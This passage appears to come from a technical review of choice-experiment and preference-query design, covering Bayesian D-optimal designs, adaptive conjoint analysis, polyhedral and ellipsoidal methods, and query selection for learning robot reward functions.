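A third pass changes nothing. The resulting questionnaire has the lowest D-error of all 630 possible questionnaires with two different queries. One of its queries makes people trade speed against distance. In the other, the first route is better on both features, and 88% of people choose it. That query helps to show how consistently people act on their preferences.

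In larger problems, the algorithm can stop at a design that no single replacement improves, even though changing two alternatives together would, so it needs several random starts. Researchers don't agree on how many are enough, and Liu and Tang cite studies that used 100, 250 and 1,000. For one design small enough to check every possibility, Sándor and Wedel found that their own search reached the optimum in 46% of 1,000 runs and came within 3% of it in the rest.

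The list of candidates can also become too long. Ten attributes with four levels each give more than a million profiles. The coordinate-exchange algorithm, which Mao and colleagues describe as the most widely used today, changes one attribute of one alternative at a time. In this example, it would test 30 changes per alternative instead of a million.

### What the anticipated weights save

Huber and Zwerina applied their method to five designs. The new versions needed 10–50% fewer respondents than designs that assume zero weights to reach the same precision.

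These savings apply when the anticipated weights are right. When Huber and Zwerina tested strongly misspecified weights, they reported that the gains were "diminished, but still substantial". Golek (2005), in *Designs for Stated Preference Experiments*, found that the loss varies widely with the distance between the true and anticipated weights.

*D-efficient or deficient?* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested larger errors in the assumed preferences and reached a much less favourable conclusion. The researchers simulated travellers choosing between two modes of transport that differed in time and cost, and compared designs of 200 choice tasks. One design assumed that people value their time at $20 an hour. It performed well when the true value was between $10 and $30, but it was the least efficient design below $5 and above $40. A random selection of tasks was reliable over a much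 wider range, up to about $80. The most robust design at high values was an orthogonal one from which the researchers had removed every task where one option was both cheaper and faster.

The simulation probably exaggerates how fragile such designs are, because its travellers make very few errors. One dollar changes the reward by 1, so 95% of travellers choose the better option when it is better by three dollars. If travellers can pay $10 to save half an hour and value time at $20 an hour, they are indifferent, and p(1 − p) is 0.25. At $30 an hour, the reward difference is 5 and p(1 − p) falls to 0.007. At $50 an hour, the difference is 15, and practically everyone pays. We would then learn little from a questionnaire full of such tasks except that people value time at well over $20 an hour. If people answered less consistently, the information would fall more slowly as their value of time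 moved away from $20 an hour.

Two hundred random tasks will include many different trade-offs by chance, but a handful may not. Huber and Zwerina's savings therefore seem most relevant to short questionnaires on familiar subjects, where researchers can predict the weights fairly well. Walker and colleagues give good reason to select tasks at random and remove the obvious ones when there are hundreds of different tasks and researchers have little idea of the weights.

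However, their advice about obvious tasks depends on the goal. They wanted to estimate only the value of time, which is a ratio of two weights. The robot search above kept an easy query because D-error also depends on how precisely the weights' overall size is estimated.

### From a single guess to a distribution

A Bayesian D-optimal design minimises the average D-error over a prior distribution of the weights. Software estimates this average by drawing many sets of weights from the prior and calculating the design's D-error for each. Sándor and Wedel introduced this approach to choice experiments. Mao and colleagues average the logarithm of the determinant instead, which reduces the influence of draws where the design does very badly.

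Suppose we think the robot's weights are equally likely to be (1, 2) or (3, 1). The table shows the best pair of queries from the nine routes under different assumptions.

| Assumption behind the design | Difference vectors | D-error if weights are (1, 2) | D-error if weights are (3, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights are zero | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 5.31 | 11.61 | 8.46 |
| Weights are (1, 2) | (1, −1) and (1, 0.5) | 4.64 | 12.20 | 8.42 |
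| Weights are (3, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, −1) | 6.96 | 6.96 | 6.96 |
| Either is equally likely | (0.5, 1) and (1, −1) | 5.68 | 7.77 | 6.72 |

The design for (1, 2) needs 13% fewer respondents than the zero-weight design when those are the true weights, but 5% more when the true weights are (3, 1). The Bayesian design is not the best for either set of weights, but it avoids the worst results.

Sándor and Wedel tested their method on a new membership card for a university sports club. Two managers drew graphs of what share of students they thought would choose each version of the card. The researchers turned these graphs into a prior and used it to build a Bayesian design of 15 pairs. They built another 15 pairs with Huber and Zwerina's approach, using their own plausible guesses for the weights. Then 58 students answered all 30 pairs.

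With the Bayesian design, standard errors were 30–50% lower for most of the weights, and the expected error in predicting other choices was about 20% lower. The improvement for the weights as a whole was smaller. A 30% lower standard error means that about half as many respondents would give the same precision, but the D-error, which summarizes precision across all the weights, fell only from 0.31 to 0.27, equivalent to 13% fewer respondents. Some weights were estimated no more precisely than before. The managers' beliefs were also imperfect, since the estimates for two of the ten weights fell well outside the ranges they had given.

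The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from averaging over a distribution, because the two designs also started from different guesses. Sándor and Wedel's simulations isolate the effect of averaging by giving both designs the same central guess. Averaging then reduced the number of respondents needed by about 10% with moderately uncertain priors and 15–22% with very uncertain ones. When the true weights were very close to the guess, the single-guess design tended to do better.

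A prior that is too narrow gives little protection. In the study by Walker and colleagues, a Bayesian design with a standard deviation of $6 an hour deteriorated at about $50, as did the design based on a single guess. Doubling the standard deviation moved that point to about $80, close to where the random design deteriorated.

Priors can also contain unintended assumptions. *Recommendations on the use of Bayesian optimal designs for choice experiments* (2008) argues that some published priors are internally inconsistent. The coding of attributes with several levels can cause this. Analysts often estimate a weight for every level except the last, and set the last weight to minus the sum of the others. If an attribute has six levels and the first five weights have independent priors with variance 1, the last weight has a variance of 5, although the researcher has no reason to be less certain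 about it. In some of their priors, Mao and colleagues give the estimated weights a slight negative correlation so that all levels have the same variance.

### Using a pilot study

Researchers can take a prior from earlier studies, experts, or a pilot study. In a pilot study, a small group answers a preliminary questionnaire, which researchers may design by assuming that the weights are zero or by assuming only their obvious signs, such as a negative weight on price. They then use the estimated weights as the centre of the prior and their standard errors as its spread.

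Small pilots give rough priors. If 50 people answer the robot query (1, 0), the standard error of the speed weight is about 0.32, so the estimate could easily be 0.7 or 1.3 when the true weight is 1. Treating the estimate as exact would discard this information about its uncertainty.

Walker and colleagues simulated surveys with 1,000 responses, using 50 or 200 of them for a pilot. A Bayesian design that used the pilot's estimates and their standard errors worked better than one that used the estimates alone. But at moderate values of time, neither beat a single design that assumed zero weights and used all 1,000 responses, and removing the obvious tasks improved that design. Pilots helped more when people's values of time were extreme.

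Results from real respondents are more encouraging. Walker and colleagues describe a study of airline choices in which Michiel Bliemer and John Rose ran pilots and then compared two Bayesian designs with an orthogonal design of 108 tasks. Both Bayesian designs gave lower standard errors, even though one of them had only 18 different tasks.

### Better searches

For a given prior, a better search can still find a better questionnaire. Mao and colleagues use simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes a random change to one attribute of one alternative. The algorithm always accepts a change that improves the criterion. It accepts a change that lowers the criterion by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during the search. Early on, it can therefore pass through worse designs on the way to better ones. If it accepts no changes for 1,000 steps, it raises the temperature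 again.

Mao and colleagues gave this annealing method and coordinate exchange the same computing time on problems with six attributes and 17 weights. The coordinate-exchange designs were on average 96.4% to 99.5% as efficient as the annealed ones, depending on the prior, and the gap was largest when the prior was most uncertain. The improvement takes only computing time, but it is small compared with the effect of a good or bad prior.

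Liu and Tang assign each possible choice set a share of the answers and let the shares vary continuously, instead of searching through individual questionnaires. They can then use the equivalence theorem to confirm that a set of shares is optimal, which random restarts cannot do. They use these shares to build a different questionnaire for each respondent. This matters in their model because people's weights differ, and the researcher wants to estimate both the average weights and how much they vary. Compared with separately searching for a few questionnaires and dividing them among the respondents, their method improved efficiency by 12.5% to 16.6% and took 12% to 20% of the computing time.

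### Partial profiles

Queries are hard to read when the alternatives differ in many attributes, so a partial-profile design varies only some attributes within each query and holds the others constant. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (Mao and Kessels, 2026) cites evidence that such designs reduced dropout by 30% and increased the consistency of choices by 33%.

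The disadvantage of holding some attributes constant is that each answer covers fewer attributes. Mao and Kessels discuss a survey about healthcare priorities that held three of its seven attributes constant in each pair. If the weights are close to zero and every attribute varies equally often, each attribute gets four-sevenths of the information it would get from full profiles, so the survey needs 75% more answers. More consistent answers could make up for this. Information grows with the square of the logit scale μ, so if a 33% increase in consistency means that μ also rises by 33%, the information rises by about 77%, which almost cancels out the loss. The loss is also smaller when the weights are large, because the choice between two alternatives that differ on every attribute is then often predictable.

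The researcher also has to decide which attributes to hold constant in each query. Earlier algorithms first chose the constant attributes, usually letting attributes with more levels vary more often because they have more weights to estimate, and then used coordinate exchange to fill in the levels. Mao and Kessels use simulated annealing to choose the constant attributes and the levels together.

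Holding an attribute constant across the options in a query helps most when the effect of one attribute depends on another. For example, people can't judge how bad a severe migraine is without knowing how long it lasts. Comparing two long migraines of equal duration but different severity helps show how much severity matters when a migraine is long. Attributes that interact should therefore be held constant more often, which is the opposite of minimal overlap.

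Researchers rarely know in advance which interactions exist. The healthcare survey allowed for 12 interaction weights, but the final model included only the interactions with two of the attributes. Mao and Kessels therefore look for designs that perform reasonably well under several models, instead of optimising for one that the analyst may later abandon.

### Pairs, larger sets and rankings

Larger choice sets give people more to choose from, but they don't always give the analyst more information. When all the weights are zero, the information about an attribute depends on how evenly its levels are spread within the choice set. Let s_l be the share of alternatives with level l, and let L be the number of levels. The average information about the attribute's weights is then proportional to

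(1 − Σ s_l²) / (L − 1).

A pair of alternatives can show at most two levels of an attribute, so the sum of the levels' squared shares is at least one half. Three alternatives can show three levels, which lowers the minimum to one third. But if the attribute has only two levels, one of them must appear at least twice among three alternatives, which raises the minimum to five ninths.

The table compares the information from each query with that from a pair, assuming the levels are spread as evenly as possible. A full ranking of three alternatives counts as two choices, first the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two.

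| Levels per attribute | Choose from 2 | Choose from 3 | Choose from 4 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.33 |

When respondents only choose their favorite from each set, pairs do well. A set of three gives at most a third more information than a pair, but respondents have to read 50% more alternatives. Ranking all three looks better because respondents have already read them and only have to give one more answer, though that answer takes some extra effort.

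Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek derive the information matrix for rankings, which shows how much information each further step in a ranking adds. In their simulations, designs optimised for rankings were only slightly better than Bayesian D-optimal designs for single choices. Researchers who want rankings can therefore use a good design for single choices and lose little information.

Language-model developers have also collected rankings, but they often convert them into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports that the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, asked people to rank several responses to each prompt and then used every possible pair. A ranking of three responses gives three pairs, but they aren't independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Treating them as independent overstates the information by 29% in the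 zero-weight calculation. Other researchers score several responses with a reward model and keep only the best and worst, which discards the responses in between.

Tang and Feng instead train language models directly on the choice of the best response, or on a ranking of the top few. Their framework can use the logit model or a model based on the order of the responses. In tests with three language models of seven to nine billion parameters, it consistently outperformed competing methods, most of which learn from pairs.

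## Adapting each question to earlier answers

People's weights differ, so a query that is informative for someone who cares mostly about speed may have an obvious answer for someone who cares mostly about safety. Instead of giving everyone the same questionnaire, an adaptive design uses each person's earlier answers to choose their next query. But errors in the earlier answers then affect which queries are chosen, which can bias the estimates or lead the software to ask about the wrong range of weights.

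### Adaptive conjoint analysis

Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a program from Sawtooth Software, was an early and popular method. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, report that it made up 37% of the company's sales in 2001. ACA's rule for choosing questions had not changed since programmers wrote it for the Apple II in the late 1970s.

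In adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), respondents first rate how much each feature matters to them. They then see pairs of profiles and rate how strongly they prefer one to the other on a numerical scale. After each of these ratings, ACA re-estimates the weights by least squares and searches for a new pair whose profiles have nearly equal estimated reward. This applies the utility balance principle to each respondent separately.

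Balance gives choices a high p(1 − p), but it has no such benefit for ratings, because a rating has the same error variance whether or not the two profiles are close. Perfectly balanced pairs still give no information about the overall size of the weights. In a simulation by Hauser and Toubia, ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design.

In Hauser and Toubia's study of laptop bags, the estimated response error was 16% larger for ACA's balanced questions than for fixed orthogonal ones. Supporters of balanced questions had hoped that difficult comparisons would instead reduce error by making people think harder.

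### How balanced ratings bias the estimates

We can see the bias in the delivery robot example, where the true weights are 1 for speed and 2 for distance from pedestrians. Suppose people rate the reward difference between two routes with an error e, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The first question compares a slow route far from pedestrians with a fast route close to them. The true difference is 1, so the rating is 1 + e. In 84% of cases the rating is positive, which suggests that speed matters less than distance. A question about speed alone then looks more balanced than one about distance alone, so the program asks it. The answer gives an unbiased estimate of the speed weight, and adding the first rating to it gives an estimate of the distance weight. But the program asks this question only when e is above −1. In those cases e averages 0.29, so the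 distance estimate averages 2.29 instead of 2.

In the other 16% of cases, e is below −1 and averages −1.53. Speed appears to matter more, so the program asks about distance alone and subtracts the first rating from the answer to estimate the speed weight. That estimate averages 2.53 instead of 1.

Averaged over all cases, both estimates are too high by 0.24. This is 24% of the speed weight but only 12% of the distance weight, so the program also underestimates the importance of distance relative to speed. Hauser and Toubia prove that both estimated weights are biased upward in this two-feature problem, the smaller one by a larger percentage.

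They compare the general mechanism to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value. When a program picks the pair with the smallest predicted difference out of many, it tends to pick one whose difference it has underestimated. The actual rating is then larger than predicted, and the program usually raises its estimates in response.

In a simulation with ten features and 1,000 respondents, the smallest weight came out 18% too high and most of the larger ones 11–12% too high. The bias disappeared when Hauser and Toubia kept the same questions but drew new response errors, and also when they removed utility balance from the program's selection rule. These tests are good evidence that the bias comes from choosing balanced questions based on earlier errors.

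In that simulation, the bias lowered estimates of what people would pay for the features by only about 6% on average. The estimates fell because the bias inflated the small weight on price more than most of the other weights. The difference was much larger in real data from the laptop bag study, where estimates of what people would pay for a handle were $15.54 using the fixed questions and $27.91 using ACA's. However, different people answered the two sets of questions, with only 80 to 90 in each group, so chance probably explains part of the gap.

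Differences between people cause another bias, even if nobody makes an error. After the first question, ACA asks each person about the feature that matters less to them. So the people who answer the speed question care relatively little about speed, and averaging their answers underestimates how much the whole population cares about it. In a simulation with varied respondents, fitting one set of weights to everyone's ratings gave estimates 41% too low on average.

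### Why the concern is weaker for choices

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argue that an analyst who works from the likelihood can ignore how the program chose its questions. Write q_k for a person's kth query and y_k for the answer. Given weights w, the probability of the whole record is the product, over all k, of

P(q_k | earlier queries and answers) × P(y_k | q_k, w).

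The first factor describes how the program selects queries, which depends on the earlier answers but not on w itself. This factor is therefore the same for every w and cancels when we compare how well different weights fit. That leaves the likelihood we would use for a fixed questionnaire with the same queries.

The argument holds only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced the choice of questions. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* shows that the ten-feature simulation did not meet this condition, because it used people's direct ratings of the features to choose questions but left those ratings out of the estimation.

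Even when the analysis includes every answer, its estimates can be too high on average for a person with particular weights. The robot example used both answers and still overestimated both weights. The likelihood argument supports only the claim that a Bayesian analysis needs no correction for adaptive questions. If the prior matches the population, the estimates are right on average across people, but they may be too high for some people and too low for others.

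In simulations with choice questions, Hauser and Toubia found no significant difference in bias between fixed orthogonal queries and the adaptive queries of the polyhedral method, described below. They tested only one setting, with 200 simulated people who answered fairly noisily. The result gives no reason to avoid adaptive choice questions, but the test is too narrow to show that they never cause bias.

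### The polyhedral method

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) uses a geometric method to adapt choice queries to each respondent. If people made no errors, choosing route A over route B would show that the reward difference w·z is at least zero. It would also rule out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary. After several answers, the remaining weights form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and the method chooses queries that shrink it quickly.

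The steps for a comparison are:

1. Find the feasible region, which contains every set of weights that fits the answers so far. Before the first query, it contains all non-negative weights that add up to 100.
2. Find the region's analytic centre, the point that maximises the geometric mean of the distances to its sides. This is the working estimate of the weights.
3. Approximate the region by an ellipsoid around the centre, and find the ellipsoid's longest axis. This is the direction in which the weights are most uncertain.
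4. Follow the axis from the centre in both directions until it meets the region's boundary. The two endpoints are very different sets of weights that both fit the answers.
5. For each endpoint, find the alternative that a person with those weights would like best, subject to a limit on its reward at the central weights.
6. Ask the person to choose between the two alternatives, discard the weights that don't fit the answer, and start again.

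The limit in step 5 prevents both alternatives from having the best level of every feature. Since each alternative comes close to the limit, their rewards are nearly equal at the central weights, and the boundary between weights that favour one and weights that favour the other passes near the centre. Either answer then removes about half of the region. If one endpoint describes someone who cares mainly about speed and the other someone who cares mainly about distance from people, the query will offer a fast route close to people and a slow route far from them.

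Many cuts through the centre would halve the region, but a cut across the longest axis produces more compact pieces and reduces uncertainty in the direction where it is greatest. If the region is long and thin, a cut along its length would make it even thinner and leave that uncertainty unchanged. For queries with four alternatives, the method uses the four endpoints of the two longest axes.

This kind of balance is less harmful than the perfect balance discussed earlier, where everyone was indifferent between the alternatives. Here the alternatives have equal reward only at the centre of the region. A real person's weights are usually elsewhere, so the person often has a clear preference that the analyst can't predict.

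With only two features, the method amounts to a binary search. The weights add up to 100, so the only unknown is speed's weight, which is 33.3 for the robot.

| Difference vector z | Speed share at which the routes are equal | Better route | Chance of choosing it | Feasible shares after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 50 | B | 0.73 | 0 to 50 |
| (1, −0.33) | 25 | A | 0.58 | 25 to 50 |
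| (1, −0.6) | 37.5 | B | 0.55 | 25 to 37.5 |

Three correct answers narrow the range to an eighth of its original width, but the chance that all three are correct is only 23%. If the person chooses A in the first query, the method restricts speed's share to between 50 and 100, and no later answer can move the estimate below 50. The queries also become harder as the search approaches the true share, so errors become more likely.

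The method cannot detect such a mistake. Each query cuts through the feasible region, so some weights always fit all the answers, however many are wrong.

### When the polyhedral method beat random questions

Toubia and colleagues compared four ways to design 16 queries, each with four alternatives described by four features with four levels each. The first design was random and the second was orthogonal. For the third, the researchers used a simulated pilot study to improve a fixed questionnaire with Huber and Zwerina's relabelling and swapping. The fourth was the polyhedral method. The researchers simulated 1,000 respondents for each condition.

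The study varied how much people's weights differed and how accurately people answered. In the noisy condition, the best and worst levels of a typical feature differed by 1 in reward, so 73% of people would choose an alternative with the best level over an otherwise identical one with the worst. In the accurate condition, the difference was 6, and almost everyone would choose the better alternative.

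The table shows errors in the estimated weights, on a scale where the average absolute weight is 1. The estimates come from hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each person's weights from their own answers and the distribution of weights across the whole sample.

| Answers | People's weights | Random | Orthogonal | Fixed, using a pilot | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Varied | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.570 |
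| Accurate | Similar | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.418 |
| Noisy | Varied | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.928 |
| Noisy | Similar | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 | 1.033 |

With accurate answers, the polyhedral method had the lowest error. When people's weights varied, its error was 30% lower than that of orthogonal questions, but only 4% lower than that of random ones. Toubia and colleagues also report that errors were about 12% lower with 24 queries than with 16. At that rate, about three more random queries would make up the 4% difference. Polyhedral and random questions were about equally good at predicting which of several new profiles a person would choose, with success rates of 62.6% and 62.7%.

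Random questions may have done well here because each person got a different set. Hierarchical Bayes combines information across people, so it works better when the sample answers a wide variety of questions. Also, orthogonal designs are optimal only when all the weights are zero, which is far from true in the accurate condition.

With noisy answers, the polyhedral method lost its advantage. When people also had similar preferences, fixed orthogonal questions were the most accurate, because adapting to individuals had little benefit and a high risk of fitting errors in their answers. No design did well in this condition. After 16 queries, the typical error was still about as large as the average weight.

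Real respondents may fall between these conditions. Toubia and colleagues used the method to help a business school redesign its executive programmes, and 354 people each answered 12 queries with four programmes per query. The estimated weights for the best and worst levels of a typical feature differed by about 3, which implies that 95% of people would choose the better level. The method ran fast enough for a web survey, and 95% of the respondents who started this part completed it. The study did not compare designs, because the school needed a single method for everyone.

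### Allowing for wrong answers

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, changed the method so that an answer makes some weights less likely instead of ruling them out. They assume a person picks the better of two alternatives with a fixed probability r. If a query cuts the feasible region in half, the new belief is a mixture of a uniform distribution over the half that fits the answer, with weight 2r − 1, and a uniform distribution over the whole region, with weight 2 − 2r.

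For the robot's first query, r is 0.73, so the mixture weights are 0.46 and 0.54. After a person chooses B, the probability that speed's share is below 50 is 0.46 plus half of 0.54, or 73%. If that answer is wrong, the correct half still has a 27% probability, which later answers can increase. If r is 1, the method is the same as the original one.

Computation is the main difficulty. Each answer doubles the number of regions in the mixture, so there can be 65,536 after 16 queries. Once the software reaches a time limit (one second in the field study), it uses only the regions with the most weight. A fixed r is also unrealistic, because people make more errors when the alternatives are close. But in the researchers' tests, varying r over a wide range had little effect on the accuracy of the estimates.

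The mixture can also start from an informative prior instead of treating all weights as equally likely. The next table shows simulation results after eight queries, again with hierarchical Bayes estimates. Answers in the noisy condition were less noisy than in the 2004 study.

| Answers and people's weights | Random | Orthogonal | Fixed, using a pilot | Original polyhedral | Allowing for errors | Also using a prior |
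|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, varied | 0.583 | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.487 | 0.448 |
| Accurate, similar | 0.489 | 0.450 | 0.404 | 0.441 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Noisy, varied | 0.669 | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.599 | 0.586 | 0.584 |
| Noisy, similar | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.612 | 0.595 |

Allowing for mistakes in people's answers reduced the polyhedral method's error by only 1–3%. When answers were accurate, adding the prior reduced it by another 8–11%. That gain is probably an upper limit, because the prior approximated the distribution from which the researchers had drawn the true weights. The fixed questionnaire also benefited from perfect information about the average weights, and it did almost as well as the best adaptive method when people were similar. Adapting to individuals helped most when people differed and answered accurately.

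Random questions did worse than orthogonal ones here, whereas in 2004 they did better when answers were accurate. One likely reason is that each simulated person now answered a random half of the 16 orthogonal questions, so the orthogonal design, like random selection, gave different people different questions.

Toubia and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 2,255 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A manufacturer wanted to know how people felt about screw caps on good wine. Each person answered two sets of choice queries, each designed by a different method. Participants later ranked six cases of wine and had a 1 in 200 chance of winning one, although the prize was hypothetical in Australia for legal reasons. The researchers used the estimated weights to predict these rankings.

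The original polyhedral method's predictions had an average correlation of 0.468 with people's actual rankings, compared with 0.430 for orthogonal questions. The version that allows for errors achieved 0.483 in Australia and New Zealand, compared with 0.449 for a fixed questionnaire based on a pilot. In the United States the two were nearly equal, at 0.300 and 0.293. Both overall differences narrowly missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance. The experiment included no random questions, so it didn't test whether adaptive questions are better than random ones.

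Small differences in prediction can still affect a decision. For expensive wines with screw caps and a $10 discount, the fixed questionnaire predicted a market share of 44.3% and the adaptive one 39.8%.

### Two numbers for every comparison

*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019) replaces the polyhedron with a normal distribution over the weights. The region of plausible weights is then an ellipsoid, which keeps the geometry simple. The method assumes that answers follow the logit model, which allows for errors.

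Suppose that the current belief about the weights has mean w̄ and covariance matrix C. For a comparison with difference vector z, the reward difference w·z then has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s:

m = w̄·z and s = √(z′Cz).

Write the reward difference as m + st, where t has a standard normal distribution. If the person chooses A, Bayes' rule multiplies the density of t by σ(m + st), the chance of that choice. The answer gives no other information about the weights, because the chance of choosing A depends on the weights only through w·z. Let E_A and V_A be the mean and variance of t after the person chooses A. The weights then have mean

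w̄ + E_A Cz/s

and covariance matrix

C − (1 − V_A)(Cz)(Cz)′/s².

Before choosing the next query, the method approximates the updated distribution with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Calculating these only requires integrals over the single variable t, however many weights there are. In Sauré and Vielma's tests, the resulting estimates were almost identical to those from a full Bayesian calculation.

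The answer multiplies the determinant of C by V_A, or by the corresponding variance V_B if the person chooses B. With d weights, the expected D-error after the answer is therefore

(det C)^(1/d) × [P V_A^(1/d) + (1 − P) V_B^(1/d)],

where P is the chance that the person chooses A, averaged over the current belief. P, V_A and V_B depend only on m and s. To compare two queries by expected D-error, then, we only need the mean and standard deviation of the reward difference under current beliefs. The same is true if the goal is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights. It isn't true for the A-criterion or the E-criterion, because the sum of variances and the longest axis also depend on which weights the answer helps to estimate.

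Sauré and Vielma also give an approximation based on Fisher information that requires no integrals. With p = σ(m), it is

(det C)^(1/d) × [1 + p(1 − p)s²]^(−1/d).

The best next query by this measure has the largest value of p(1 − p)s², which equals p(1 − p)z′Cz. This is the quantity v(z) from the equivalence theorem, with C in place of M⁻¹. In their simulations, this version performed almost identically to the exact one.

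The formula shows how to weigh the two principles behind the polyhedral method against each other. A mean m close to zero makes the answer hard to predict, and a large s means the query tests a direction we are uncertain about. Suppose our current belief about the robot's weights has mean (1, 2), with a variance of 1 for each weight and no correlation between them.

| Difference vector z | m | s² | p(1 − p)s² | D-error after one answer, as a share of the current D-error |
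|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0.393 | 0.85 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0 | 1.25 | 0.313 | 0.87 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.91 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.95 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.96 |

The best query is (1, −1), and the perfectly balanced query, (1, −0.5), is second. The answer to (1, −1) is somewhat easier to predict, but its reward difference is more uncertain.

The rule also avoids repeating the same trade-off forever. If the estimates stayed at (1, 2), it would select (1, −1) six times and then switch to (1, 0). By then the answers would give a fairly precise estimate of the difference between the two weights, but their overall size would still be uncertain. A rule based only on balance would keep selecting (1, −0.5), and the answers would never determine that size.

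Finding the best query can still take a long search. With 12 yes-or-no features, there are 4,096 possible profiles and about 8.4 million pairs. Because the criterion depends on only two numbers, Sauré and Vielma could approximate it on an eight-by-eight grid and use a standard optimisation program to search for the best query. The program took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average to choose a query, so respondents would not notice a delay.

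### How the ellipsoidal method performed

Sauré and Vielma compared their method with the two polyhedral methods and with a robust method by Bertsimas and O'Hair, which allows a fixed fraction of the answers to be wrong. They simulated 100 people in each of four conditions, with 12 features and two alternatives per query. The table shows errors in the estimated weights, on the same scale as before. Every method started from the same prior and used the same Bayesian estimation, so the differences in error come from the choice of queries.

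| Answers and people's weights | Ellipsoidal, 8 queries | Ellipsoidal, 16 queries | Best other method, 16 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, varied | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Accurate, similar | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Noisy, varied | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Noisy, similar | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

After 16 queries, the ellipsoidal method's error was 15–20% lower than that of the best alternative in every condition. When people were similar, it did slightly better than the others with half as many queries. When people's weights varied, it nearly halved the number of queries needed if their answers were noisy, but not if they were accurate.

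The polyhedral methods were weakest when answers were noisy, and the ellipsoidal method largely solves that problem. But the experiment included no random or fixed questions, so it doesn't show how many queries adapting the questions saves. Combining its results with the earlier comparison against random questions would be misleading, because that study used four alternatives per query and gave the polyhedral method no prior.

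The results also depend on the prior, which exactly matched the distribution of the simulated people's weights in the main experiment. Sauré and Vielma therefore shifted the true average away from the prior's mean, in the condition with noisy answers and varied people. The ellipsoidal method still did best after 16 queries. But when they used hierarchical Bayes, which can use everyone's answers to correct the average, the probabilistic polyhedral method was ahead after four and eight queries. The ellipsoidal method may therefore not be the best choice for a short questionnaire when the prior is doubtful.

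Later work has changed the goal as well as how questions are chosen. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) studies recommendations that minimise worst-case regret, the most a person could lose by getting the recommended option instead of their favourite. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) chooses questions with a measure that doesn't require estimating the weights, unlike criteria based on Fisher information. *Nonparametric Discrete Choice Experiments with Machine Learning Guided Adaptive Design* (2023) drops the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features and searches for the best product directly from people's choices. It also warns that the earlier adaptive rules may be hard to extend to alternatives with very many features.

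## Query selection rules in preference-based reinforcement learning

A survey designer can combine attribute levels almost freely, but a robot can only show people behaviour it could physically carry out. Roboticists therefore usually take trajectories from a simulator or a set of recordings, pair them into candidate comparisons, and score each pair. The robot asks a person to compare the highest-scoring pair, updates its estimate of the reward function, and scores the candidates again.

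The scoring depends on how the reward is represented. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, software can keep a probability distribution over the weights, as the ellipsoidal method does. A neural network reward has thousands or millions of parameters, so an exact distribution over them is impractical to calculate. Researchers have mostly approximated it by training several networks and checking where their predictions differ.

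### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed volume removal and tested it on autonomous driving. The method starts with a probability distribution over the weights. For each comparison, let p(w) = σ(w·z) be the chance that a person with weights w picks A. If the person picks A, Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each w by p(w). The total probability then falls from 1 to P, the average of p(w) over the current distribution, and the software divides the density by P to bring the total back to 1.

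Volume removal ignores the rescaling and counts the lost probability, 1 − P, as progress. If the person picks B, the loss is P. Since A has probability P, the expected loss is

P(1 − P) + (1 − P)P = 2P(1 − P).

This is largest when P is one half, so the rule picks the comparison whose answer is hardest to predict from current beliefs. If people never made errors, that would be a good choice because the answer would rule out half the probability, which is also the aim of the polyhedral method.

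With response error, the rule can favor queries that provide no information. Suppose the delivery robot asks someone to compare a route with itself. The person picks at random, so p(w) is one half for every w, and the answer halves the density everywhere. Removing half of the volume earns the highest possible score, but rescaling restores the robot's original belief. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query with any number of identical alternatives is always optimal under this rule.

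Queries with nearly identical alternatives score almost as well. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for plates, given only that the speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits this range in half by asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but nobody could tell those two speeds apart.

Volume removal nevertheless worked in practice. Sadigh and colleagues found that it learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not generate new trajectories for them. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search. The score has many local maxima, and the software usually stops at one where the alternatives differ. A better optimiser would make the method worse because it would more often reach the global optimum, which is useless as a query.

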